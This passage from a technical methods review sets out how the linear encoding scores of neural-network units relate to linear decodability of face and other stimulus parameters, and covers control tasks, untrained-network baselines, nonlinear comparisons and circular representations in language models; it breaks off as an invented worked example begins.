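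Two of their findings weaken the idea that a network develops a linear code by learning to recognise faces. First, they could decode the face parameters more accurately from lower layers than from higher ones, which they attribute partly to the weaker nonlinearity in the lower layers. Second, they found that lower layers as well as higher ones show the pattern the axis model predicts, a ramp along the STA with flat tuning at right angles to it, so simple local filters near the input can apparently produce this pattern.

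They also ran the comparisons on AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs, a version trained on flowers, and an untrained network. The networks trained on other images reproduced some of the face-patch properties, but more weakly and with notably less tolerance of head angle. The untrained network was generally far from the face patches but came surprisingly close on some measures. The study has no encoding scores like those of 2019, so it can't supply the missing baseline. It does show that some face-like properties can arise without training on faces.

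Results from the two fully connected layers of VGG-Face are another reason to doubt a simple linear account. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed the network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and looked for units that responded strongly to several particular people. They then placed the faces on a two-dimensional map, where faces that produced similar activations in the layer were close together. Of the units selective for several people, 24.9% in the first layer and 36.5% in the second preferred people who were neighbours on the map. Such a unit's preferred region typically covered 5 to 6% of the map.

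These are layers 14 and 15 of the 2019 study, and the rise from one to the next coincides with the fall in the linear score. The two results are not directly comparable, though. Wang and colleagues built their map from the layer's own activations with a method that distorts distances, so a compact region on the map may not be compact in the space of face parameters. A unit that was linear up to a high threshold would also respond to only a few similar faces.

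Neither follow-up refits the 2019 equation. Shi and colleagues ran a different test in their 2026 macaque study, using a network's features to describe the stimuli and predict the responses of cells. The six networks in the original study date from 2014 to 2019, so their scores don't indicate how well a face-recognition network from 2025 or 2026 would do.

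## What an encoding score implies about decoding

A layer's mean encoding score does not, in general, determine whether a researcher can recover the stimulus parameters by solving the fitted equation for P, because an encoding score treats the units one at a time and a decoder combines them. Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a high score makes this recovery possible and that a low score rules it out.

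Linear decodability is worth measuring in its own right. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that if a linear decoder can extract information from a brain region, a single downstream neuron could in principle read it out directly. The same applies to a unit in a network's next layer.

### Low scores with good decoding, and the reverse

Take a layer of 4,096 units, each with a variance of 1, and suppose every unit correlates at 0.1 with one parameter, p, which also has a variance of 1. The encoding score is 0.1, so a linear function explains only 1% of each unit's variance. Now average the activations. The part that depends on p is the same in every unit, so it keeps its variance of 0.01. The residuals partly cancel. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their variance falls from 0.99 to 0.99/4,096, or 0.00024. The average therefore decodes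 p with

R² = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00024) = 0.98

With only 100 units, the residual variance of the average is 0.0099 and R² is 0.50.

Correlated residuals can greatly reduce R². Suppose every pair of residuals correlates at 0.1 and all the units have the same weight on p. Averaging can't remove the part that the residuals share, so the average's residual variance levels off near 0.099 and R² is 0.09, whether the layer has 4,096 units or a million. But if half the units have a weight of +0.1 and the other half −0.1, subtracting one half's average from the other's cancels the shared part, and R² returns to 0.98.

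Decoding can also be poor when the encoding score is perfect. Suppose every unit is an exact linear function of 50 uncorrelated parameters, but all the units vary along the same direction in parameter space. The layer then encodes only one number, the face's position along that direction. If the direction is a vector w of length 1 and the parameters are standardised, the decoding R² for parameter j is wⱼ². These squares add up to 1, so the mean R² is 1/50, or 0.02.

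| Invented layer | Encoding score | Decoding R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, uncorrelated residuals | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 units, uncorrelated residuals | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 units, residuals correlated at 0.1, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 units, residuals correlated at 0.1, half the weights negative | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Any number of exactly linear units reading one direction of 50 | 1 | 0.02 (mean of 50) |

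These values are calculated assuming unlimited data, not measured in networks. The first four rows also assume that the whole layer is devoted to a single parameter, which favors a high R². If 4,096 units with uncorrelated residuals were divided evenly among 50 parameters, R² would be 0.45 for each parameter.

For generated faces, a network's residuals are nonlinear functions of the same 50 parameters, not random noise. The calculation only requires the residuals to be uncorrelated across the stimuli, and many nonlinear functions can meet this requirement. From 50 independent, normally distributed parameters, one can build 1,275 mutually uncorrelated functions of degree two and another 22,100 of degree three.

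Still, correlated residuals are probably normal, because the units of a layer share their inputs. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes the equivalent in the brain, where cortical neurons inherit noise from a smaller input population. Some of this noise is indistinguishable from the signal, so averaging over more neurons doesn't remove it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* adds that a large population fed by a much smaller one is highly redundant, since it can't contain more information than it receives. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* recorded neurons responding to patterns that drifted in different directions, and found that correlated noise limited how well a linear decoder could tell the directions apart.

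### The condition for accurate decoding

Both kinds of failure come from one formula. For a single stimulus, write the layer's activations as

r = Tp + b + e

where e is the column of residuals and S is their covariance matrix, with one row and one column per unit. Let the parameters be standardised and uncorrelated. A least-squares encoding fit leaves e uncorrelated with p, and the linear decoder with the smallest squared error is then

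p̂ = Tᵀ(TTᵀ + S)⁻¹(r − b)

The covariance matrix of its errors is

(I + J)⁻¹, where J = TᵀS⁻¹T

J is a 50 × 50 matrix that compares the weights with the residuals. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in the parameter space, and the eigenvalue λ shows how strongly the layer as a whole responds along that direction relative to the residuals. The R² for decoding a face's position along the eigenvector is λ/(1 + λ). Averaged over the 50 parameters, it is

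mean R² = (1/50) Σₖ λₖ/(1 + λₖ)

Accurate decoding of all the parameters therefore requires every eigenvalue to be large. An R² of 0.9 along a direction requires λ = 9. If T doesn't have full column rank, the face can change in some direction without changing any unit's linear prediction. The eigenvalue for that direction is zero, and no linear decoder can recover changes along it. In an exactly linear layer, S is zero and has no inverse, but in the limit as S approaches zero, λ becomes infinite in the directions that T covers and stays zero in the others. Full column rank is then sufficient for accurate decoding. With any residual, the weights must also be large compared with S.

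The encoding score of unit i uses much less of this information:

rᵢ² = |tᵢ|² / (|tᵢ|² + Sᵢᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the unit's row of T. The score depends on the row's length and one diagonal entry of S, but not on the row's direction. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) makes the same criticism of encoding models in general, which usually fit each unit separately and can miss information that exists only in the pattern across many units.

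If the residuals are uncorrelated, there is at least a connection between the totals:

Σₖ λₖ = Σᵢ rᵢ²/(1 − rᵢ²)

The encoding scores determine the sum of the eigenvalues but not how that sum is divided among directions. Layer 15 of VGG-Face, for example, has 4,096 units and a mean encoding score close to 0.4. If every unit scored exactly 0.4, the sum would be 780. That sum would give a mean R² of 0.94 if split evenly over 50 directions, but 0.02 if concentrated in one of them. Correlated residuals could lower the mean R² further or, with suitable weights, raise it. The encoding score alone gives almost no information about which of these cases holds.

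The formula also explains why more units stopped helping in the equal-weights example. The shared part of those residuals has the same effect on the layer as a random change in p itself. If ε is the variance of that change, then, as *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* shows for neurons,

λ = λ₀/(1 + ελ₀)

where λ₀ is the value without the shared part. However large λ₀ becomes, λ stays below 1/ε. In the example ε is 9.9, so λ can't exceed 0.10 and R² can't exceed 0.09.

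Since λ grows with the number of units but the mean encoding score doesn't, a wide layer has an advantage in decoding. Comparisons between layers should use the same number of units from each.

### Inverting the fit or fitting a decoder

The literal way to "invert" the encoding equation is to use the pseudo-inverse of T:

p̂ = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ(r − b)

This requires full column rank and recovers p exactly when there are no residuals. When there are residuals, it treats them all as equally large and uncorrelated, and it doesn't shrink its predictions when the evidence is weak. For the 100 units in the first row of the table, its predictions correlate with p at 0.71, the highest correlation any linear decoder could reach, but they vary so much that R² is only 0.01 instead of 0.50.

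Ignoring correlated residuals can be just as misleading. Suppose one unit's activation is p + e, where e has a variance of 1 and is a nonlinear function of the face, such as the size of the shadow beside the nose. A second unit, also with a variance of 1, responds only to things unrelated to p, and its activation correlates with e at 0.9. The encoding scores are 0.71 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

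| Decoder | R² for p |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse of T | 0 |
| Best decoder using the first unit only | 0.50 |
| Best decoder using both units | 0.84 |

The best decoder subtracts 0.9 times the second unit from the first, which removes most of the shadow. The pseudo-inverse gives the second unit no weight, because its encoding weight is zero, and so leaves the shadow in. Dropping units with poor encoding scores before decoding would do the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the converse mistake of reading a large decoder weight as a sign that the unit carries the information. The second unit in this example has a large decoder weight even though it carries none of the information.

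The optimal decoder looks as though it needs separate estimates of T and S, but a decoding regression fitted directly to the data gives the same answer. With centred data, its weights are PRᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹. The encoding fit splits R into TP and a matrix of residuals E, with EPᵀ = 0 on the fitting stimuli. Substituting this gives

PRᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹ = PPᵀTᵀ(TPPᵀTᵀ + EEᵀ)⁻¹

which is the optimal decoder with the sample covariances in place of the true ones. The two approaches differ only if the researcher adds a penalty or makes an assumption about S. Fitting the decoder directly is simpler, and it is what the macaque study did with its 205 cells.

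Decoding needs more data than encoding. An encoding regression estimates 51 numbers per unit however wide the layer is, while a decoding regression needs more stimuli than units. The 4,096-unit layer allows an R² of 0.98 with unlimited data. If everything is normally distributed, ordinary least squares would reach about 0.87 on held-out faces after fitting 5,000 faces, and 0.96 after fitting 10,000. With fewer than 4,096 faces, it has no unique solution. Ridge regression is the usual remedy. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), which decodes joint angles from images with frozen vision models, also limits the decoder's weight matrix to a rank between 3 and 8. The paper selects the best layer by its held-out R², which can inflate the result, but nested cross-validation gave the same ranking of the models.

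Reducing the activations to their leading principal components before decoding is riskier, because PCA keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, and a parameter can be easy to decode from directions in which they vary little.

### One R² for each parameter

Like a mean encoding score, a mean decoding score can hide large differences between the scores it averages. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports probes of several networks that learn to predict how a simulated scene will change. For one of them, PLDM, a linear decoder's predictions correlate with the position of a block at 0.985, with the robot's joint positions at 0.695 and with its joint velocities at 0.115. Squaring these correlations gives upper limits on R² of 97%, 48% and 1%. The mean correlation is 0.60.

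For face vectors, the score also depends on how the parameters are combined. Parameters with large variances dominate a pooled R². Suppose a face vector has 50 uncorrelated parameters whose variances fall as 1/j, and a decoder recovers the first five perfectly and the rest not at all. The pooled R² is then 0.51, while the unweighted mean of the 50 R² values is 0.10. The first five parameters are also the most likely to contain head angle and lighting. Listing or plotting the 50 R² values separately, measured on held-out people, avoids the problem.

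### Studies that measured both directions

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fitted both encoding and decoding regressions to speech and text models. For wav2vec2, a speech model, the encoding regressions predicted each layer's 768 activations at about 230,000 moments of speech from a combined set of features describing acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and vocabulary. The researchers then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much the unexplained variance rose.

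A property that is easier to decode does not necessarily have more influence on the activations. From the best layers of the basic model, a decoder could identify the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing speaker identity from the encoding regression reduced the fit less than removing either the speech sounds or the acoustics. The encoding and decoding results differed more in a version trained to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything the regression explained and speech sounds for almost nothing, yet a decoder could still recover the speech sounds with accuracy well above baseline.

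A feature can have a low encoding score and still be decoded accurately. By the formula above, a feature that explains half a percent of the variance in each of 768 units can be decoded with an R² of 0.79 if the residuals are uncorrelated. Shen and colleagues caution against ranking features too strictly by the encoding results, since a group with more numbers in it has more chances to explain variance.

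In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) compared encoding and decoding in eight vision models. The images showed two spheres on a checkered floor, rendered so that the centres of the spheres stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved around them. The parameter was the viewing angle, represented by its cosine and sine. One regression predicted how the activations changed with the angle, using the same weights for every scene. Another predicted the angle from the activations for a single image. Ding tested both on scenes not used to fit them.

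| Model | Encoding R² | Decoding error, familiar camera paths | Decoding error, outside the fitted camera range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.87 | 6.9° | 22.3° |
| PixArt-α | 0.71 | 4.6° | 6.5° |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 4.2° | 8.3° |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 2.7° | 8.0° |
| MAE | 0.53 | 2.4° | 6.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 3.0° | 7.5° |

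The model with the best encoding fit has the worst decoder. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between encoding R² and decoding error on familiar paths is 0.67, so if anything, better encoding fits went with less accurate decoding. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison is loose because Ding chose the best layer separately for encoding and decoding, and the encoding regression used activations with each camera path's average subtracted. Even so, no one could have predicted the decoding errors in the table from the encoding scores.

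### Decoding places, dates and positions

In the best-known decoding study of continuous parameters, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They fitted ridge regressions from the activations to latitude and longitude, or to a date, choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation on the fitting set.

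Word statistics alone can account for a good part of these high scores. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) ran the same test on static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to occur near it.

| Source of the predictors | R² for the location of places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.560 | 0.421 |
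| fastText word vectors | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.835 |

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much one could predict from the spelling of a place's name. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling accounted for between half and two-thirds of the raw R². The language models' activations still recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so most of the remainder is information beyond the name. The result was much weaker for places in New York City, where the 7-billion-parameter model reached an R² of only 0.22. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole boroughs, the decoder did only slightly better than chance on them.

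A layer may also represent a parameter along a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the same data, with 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 American places. Its method searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear decoder can predict well from the activations. This suits a layer in which the years lie along a curve, whereas a plain decoding regression tests only whether the year itself is a linear function of the activations.

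Decoding scores in recent work on images vary widely. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) decoded the location of landmarks from photographs. MetaCLIP-large, trained on captioned images, reached an R² of 0.70, while models trained on images alone did much worse. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) decoded the position of a robot's hand from a model that controls the robot. On houses left out of the fitting, R² was 0.998 and the error was 1.1 centimetres. Many such models receive the arm's joint angles as an input, which would make the hand's position much easier to work out than anything they must infer from a picture.

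Ding's study has the most demanding test of the decoder, because it includes cameras outside the range used for fitting. Within that range, a small neural network that saw only measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and positions, decoded the angle with an error of 2.4°. This was about as good as the vision models, so good decoding within the range could come from a few simple cues. Outside it, the small network's error rose to 63°, while seven of the eight vision models stayed between 6° and 9°. With scanned household objects, no single set of encoding weights fitted all the scenes, and only some of the vision models kept their advantage outside the range. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE did best there and still beat the small network, while the errors of both diffusion transformers rose above the 90° expected from guessing.

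### Control tasks

A linear decoder for 50 parameters and 4,096 units has more than 200,000 weights, enough to learn a good deal on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. A decoder that predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations, for example, might have memorised that "walk" is a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the control as giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabelling the whole corpus with those tags. The tags have no connection with grammar, so a decoder can succeed only by learning which word goes with which tag. The decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear decoders more selective than small neural networks of similar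 accuracy.

For continuous parameters, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values among the stimuli, refitted the decoder, repeated this ten times and reported

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

A full shuffle is a weak control, because nothing the decoder learns about the fitting stimuli can help it on the test stimuli. If the control decoder predicts the mean and the errors are squared, the formula gives the ordinary held-out R². If the control decoder overfits, its error exceeds the variance of the target, and the reduction in error comes out higher than R². *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a related check that replaces the activations with random vectors. Both checks can catch mistakes in the code, such as test data leaking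 into the fit, but not memorisation of individual people.

For faces, a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control is to assign each person a random vector of 50 numbers and use it for all of that person's pictures. In an extreme case, a 500-unit layer would produce the same activations for every picture of a person. If the activations for 249 people are in general position, the decoder can fit any assignment of vectors exactly. When the same people appear in the test set, the control R² is 1, so a high R² on the real parameters is worthless as evidence. If the test people are new, the control R² is zero or below.

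This example also shows a limit of the method. A high control score is usually taken to mean that the decoder is too powerful, but here it is high because the layer identifies people, as a face-recognition network is meant to do. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with words. Its decoder scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper questioned the assumption that a random labelling can't already be available in the activations.

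More specific controls are easier to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts from a language model's internal state whether copying that state into another run will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could score well using position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real decoders beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. In a face experiment, the second control would shuffle the face vectors among pictures with the same head angle and lighting. A decoder that does as well on the shuffled vectors as on the real ones has recovered the head angle and lighting but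 nothing about the person.

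## Controls and nonlinear comparisons

Testing whether a unit is linear requires comparing the linear function with alternatives, which an encoding score alone does not do. Even a unit with a curved response can score well over a short range, and only a curve fitted to the same data would show that the straight line is the wrong model. The checks below make such comparisons, starting with the easiest to run. Each keeps the stimuli, splits and scoring of the original regression, so that only one thing changes at a time.

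### Shuffled parameters

The researcher randomly shuffles the face vectors among the images, refits the regression, scores it on the held-out images, and repeats this a few hundred times. The real score should be well above all the shuffled ones. If the shuffled scores are well above zero, information is probably leaking from the test set into the fit. When there are several pictures of each person, the shuffle should keep each person's vectors together and reassign them as a group to another person, for the same reason as in the control tasks for decoders.

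Shuffled scores can also average below zero. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, predicted brain activity in eight folds and pooled the predictions before computing r. A regression that finds no signal predicts roughly the mean response to its fitting stimuli. If responses in the held-out fold happen to be high, the mean of the other seven folds is lower, so the regression predicts lower values for the fold with higher responses. With 720 stimuli in eight folds, about 7/719 of the variance falls between folds by chance, and the expected correlation is about −√(7/719), or −0.10. Leutenegger measured −0.092 for a model that always predicted the mean. A real score of 0.03 from this procedure is therefore more than 0.03 above chance.

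A linear fit that outperforms the shuffled control shows only that the parameters have some linear relationship with the activation, which is very weak evidence that the layer is linear.

### The same network with random weights

Next, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on the same architecture with new random weights, preferably for about five draws. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the linear fit is still real, but the architecture and the stimuli are enough to produce it without training.

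Results from other fields vary too much to predict how a trained network will compare with an untrained one. *Reason to Play* (2026), which used language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games, reports that trained models did 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as untrained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) decoded chemical properties from a network that designs molecules, and an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found both large and small gains from training in models of electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Training raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.574 to 0.767 for one model and task, and from 0.835 to 0.836 for another.

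Batch normalisation and the ridge penalty can both distort a comparison between trained and untrained networks. Batch normalisation, which many networks use, rescales activations using averages stored during training, and an untrained network has only placeholder values for these averages. A fixed ridge penalty can lower the decoding R² of an untrained network whose activations have little variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared vision networks with untrained copies whose activations had 14 to 29 times less variance. One untrained copy had a decoding R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The encoding R² changed by at most 0.0042, as expected, because multiplying every activation by a constant multiplies the encoding weights by the same constant.

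Preprocessing can create an advantage for the untrained network. Leutenegger earlier compared patterns of similarity between images and reported that an untrained network matched primary visual cortex better than a trained one. The later paper attributes this advantage to a response pattern common to all the images. Removing that pattern cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005, and under ridge regression the trained network matched better throughout. A baseline made only of local brightness and contrast did better than every network in the study.

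### Pixels and early layers

The researcher fits the same encoding regression to pixel values instead of activations to find out how much of the linear fit is already present in the image. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels keeps the regression manageable. Repeating the fit for each earlier layer shows where the score rises or falls.

Kutluozen and colleagues ran this comparison on DINOv3, a network trained on unlabeled images, using computer-drawn images with known parameters. The table gives the held-out R² of the encoding regression, pooled over all pixels or units.

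| Images | Pixels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World (cartoon people and animals) | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| dSprites (simple flat shapes) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes (a coloured object in a room) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D (an object on a robot arm) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

On SVG-World, training raised R² about eightfold, but R² for the pixels was nearly as high. On the other three sets, the trained network's activations were less linear in the parameters than the pixels were. An R² of 0.8 for a layer on 3D Shapes would therefore be evidence mainly that the layer resembles its input.

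The comparison between trained and untrained networks also depends on how the parameters are encoded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network scored 0.56 higher than the trained one when the cyclic parameters were encoded as sine–cosine pairs, but the trained network scored 0.08 higher when every parameter was encoded as a single number.

For cartoon images of a single face with 15 parameters, the trained network reached an R² of 0.47 and the untrained one 0.34. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a large face accounts for so much of the pixel variation that even random features vary with its position, size and colour. An R² of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, close to the 0.6 that Dong and colleagues reported for trained face-recognition networks. The faces, networks and averaging all differ, so we can't infer what an untrained network would have scored in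 the 2019 study. Still, the similarity of the two values makes that study's lack of an untrained baseline a serious omission.

Baselines can also strengthen a result by showing that the input and architecture can't account for the size of a linear fit. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear function of two hidden parameters explained 25% of the variance in a network's inputs and about 20% of the variance in its activations before training. After the network was trained to report the two parameters, a linear function explained 78% of the variance in its activations, or 99% when training also penalised large weights.

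### A nonlinear regression on the same splits

PCA gives a useful limit before any curve fitting. A linear function of 50 parameters can move the layer's activations only within a flat 50-dimensional subspace, and no such subspace holds more variance than the first 50 principal components. For a layer of m units, the pooled R² therefore satisfies

R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λ₅₀) / (λ₁ + … + λₘ)

where λₖ is the variance along component k. If the first 50 components hold 55% of a layer's variance on faces drawn from 50 parameters, at least 45% of the variance is nonlinear. Held-out estimates can exceed the limit slightly through sampling error. On one version of SVG-World, the limit for 12 position parameters was 0.61, and the trained network reached 0.21.

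The direct test is to add nonlinear terms to the regression. With 50 parameters, a full quadratic adds 1,275 terms, made up of 50 squares and 1,225 products of two different parameters. The products capture interactions between parameters. Adding only the squares takes less computation, but unlike with the full quadratic, the result depends on the choice of axes in parameter space.

All these terms need data. Suppose a unit's best linear function explains 50% of its variance and its best quadratic explains 80%. The approximate held-out R² with ordinary least squares, calculated by treating the extra terms as ordinary predictors, is:

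| Independent fitting stimuli | Linear | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.48 | −2.8 |
| 1,800 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 3,600 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With 1,800 faces, the quadratic model predicts less accurately than a linear model, even though the linear model is plainly wrong. Ridge regression helps, ideally with a heavier penalty on the 1,275 quadratic weights than on the 50 linear ones, so that the linear weights aren't shrunk too much. The researcher should choose the penalties by squared error, not by r. In Leutenegger's simulations, choosing by r often selected the smallest penalty available, because the penalty mainly controls the scale of the predictions, which r ignores. If the faces are generated, the simplest remedy is to generate more. Kutluozen and colleagues ran DINOv3 at about 1,100 images a second on one graphics processor, so 20,000 faces would take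 less than 20 seconds.

Kernel ridge regression can fit smoother and more general functions. It predicts a new face's activation as an offset plus a weighted sum of the face's similarities to all the fitting faces, often with similarity defined as

k(p, pᵢ) = exp(−‖p − pᵢ‖² / 2ℓ²)

With 50 independent standardised parameters, two random faces are about 10 units apart. A length scale ℓ of 1 would make every face look unrelated to every other, so the search for ℓ should start near 10.

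A small neural network can also be trained to predict the activations from the 50 parameters, but it may do worse than ridge regression for reasons unrelated to linearity. *LaVCa* (2025) compared ways of predicting brain activity and found that no nonlinear network beat ridge regression. However, nonlinear networks could beat linear models trained by the same gradient method, so the training method was limiting their performance. Fitting the network to the residuals of the ridge regression avoids this problem, because the network then only has to improve on the linear prediction.

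The gain in held-out R² from a nonlinear regression over the linear fit estimates how much of the activation is nonlinear in the parameters. It may be an underestimate, since a more flexible regression or more data might find more. For photographs, this gain is the main way to separate nonlinearity from properties that the parameters omit. For generated faces, it shows how simple the nonlinearity is. If the inputs are normally distributed, a full quadratic would raise the explained variance from 73% to 97% for a rectified unit active on half the faces, and from 37% to 80% for one active on 16%. If the linear R² is low and the quadratic adds little, the unit depends on the face in a more complicated way.

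### Fitting the middle and testing the edges

A nonlinear regression may miss curvature that is slight within the sampled range. Extrapolation is a more sensitive test, in which the researcher fits the linear function on stimuli from the middle of the range and checks its predictions for those at the edges.

With faces, it is better to do this by generating a second set with a wider spread, or by dividing the faces by their position along the unit's fitted direction. Dividing them by distance from the average face hardly works in 50 dimensions. If the parameters are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, nearly every face lies about 7 units from the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

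Correlation is the wrong score for this test because it can stay high even when a linear fit extrapolates poorly. For example, suppose a unit's activation is x + 0.3x², and a researcher fits a line for x between −1 and 1, then tests it for x between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2. The correlation between prediction and activation is 0.988 in the fitted range and 0.986 outside it, but the root-mean-square error rises from 0.09 to 0.65. The correlation stays high despite these errors because x is more widely spread in the test range, so the researcher should compare the errors directly.

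Kutluozen and colleagues tested decoders outside the range of stimulus parameters on which they were fitted. In their simulation, a decoder for an untrained network with 1,024 units was perfect within the fitted range but had an R² of 0.89 outside it. With the trained network, R² stayed at 1.00 outside the range. For the cartoon faces, a decoder of face size fitted on part of the range had an R² of 0.96 outside it with the trained network and 0.20 with the untrained one. For skin hue, R² outside the range was negative with both networks.

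### Moving across the fitted direction

If a unit is linear with weights t, then moving a face along any direction v with t·v = 0 should leave its activation unchanged. To check this, the researcher takes several dozen faces as starting points, moves each one along t and along several such directions v, and compares how much the activation varies. The macaque cells varied 8.5% as much in the one orthogonal direction tested. The weights must come from the regression, not the STA. The pictures should also change about as much along v as along t, because otherwise the activation may stay flat only because the faces look alike.

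The starting points matter because some nonlinear units don't respond to some parameters near the average face. Suppose a unit's activation is x + 0.5yz, where y is jaw width, z is head turn and all three parameters are independent with mean zero. The linear regression finds only x. With the head facing forwards (z = 0), changing the jaw width has no effect, but at z = 2 it changes the activation as much as changing x does. The products with the largest weights in the quadratic regression are a good guide to which directions to try.

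A unit fits the axis model if its response curves along its fitted direction but stays constant in perpendicular directions. Such a unit may differ from a linear one only by a threshold. If the response also changes in perpendicular directions, no curve applied to a single weighted sum can describe it. A linear response along one chosen axis can't distinguish these cases. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that the activity of many visual neurons varied approximately linearly between the images that excited them most and least, but this alone doesn't show how the neurons respond when images vary in other ways.

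### Circles and helices in language models

The linear test sometimes fails because the stimulus is described with the wrong parameters. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calendar arithmetic. If a layer held a perfect circle of seven evenly spaced days, a regression on the day's number, from 0 to 6, would explain only 33% of the variance, whichever day was numbered 0. A regression on the sine and cosine of the day's angle would explain all of it. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane, and nonlinear in another, because it needs more than one dimension.

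Even a perfect fit to the activations for the seven day names can't show whether a model represents the day as an angle on a continuous circle or as seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that times early or late in the day shift the activations towards the neighbouring day, as a continuous circle would predict. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had seven separate states. If so, seven yes-or-no parameters would describe the day better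 than an angle.

Language models appear to represent numbers on a helix. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fits activations with a linear term in the number plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and presents causal evidence that models use this structure to add. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix accounted for less of the model's behaviour than a PCA baseline did. The helix therefore captured some of the structure but missed some, which a comparison with a straight line alone would not have revealed.

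### When two sets of stimuli give different weights

A unit can also be linear on each of two stimulus sets but with different weights for each. Shi and colleagues, for example, fitted separate face and object axes to macaque face cells. In one cell, the object axis had a held-out R² of 0.62 on objects and the face axis 0.54 on faces, but the axes pointed in opposite directions in the two leading dimensions. Either regression alone would have seemed to describe that cell well. Across 151 cells, the correlation between the two axes' weights was only 0.16 for the leading feature and −0.07 for the next.

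Shi and colleagues tested whether the mismatch arose only because a fit to objects extrapolates badly to faces. They repeated the analysis on 126 face-selective units from the AlexNet layer that supplied the features. These units are close to linear in the features by construction, and their face and object axes were correlated. The cells' face and object axes also agreed at first, but the face axis later reversed.

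An ordinary feedforward unit gives one activation per image, so it can't change its axis over time. But it can have different slopes in different parts of the input space, as any rectified unit does. To look for this, the researcher fits the unit's activations separately for two sets of stimuli with the same parameters, such as faces under two kinds of lighting. Estimation error keeps the correlation between the two sets of weights below 1 even for a linear unit, so Shi and colleagues divided that correlation by the correlation between weights fitted on two random subsets of the same category.

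### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They are for three layers of one network, tested on 20,000 generated faces with 50 parameters. All values are held-out R² except in the row on movement across the fitted direction, which gives the variation in activation across that direction as a percentage of the variation along it.

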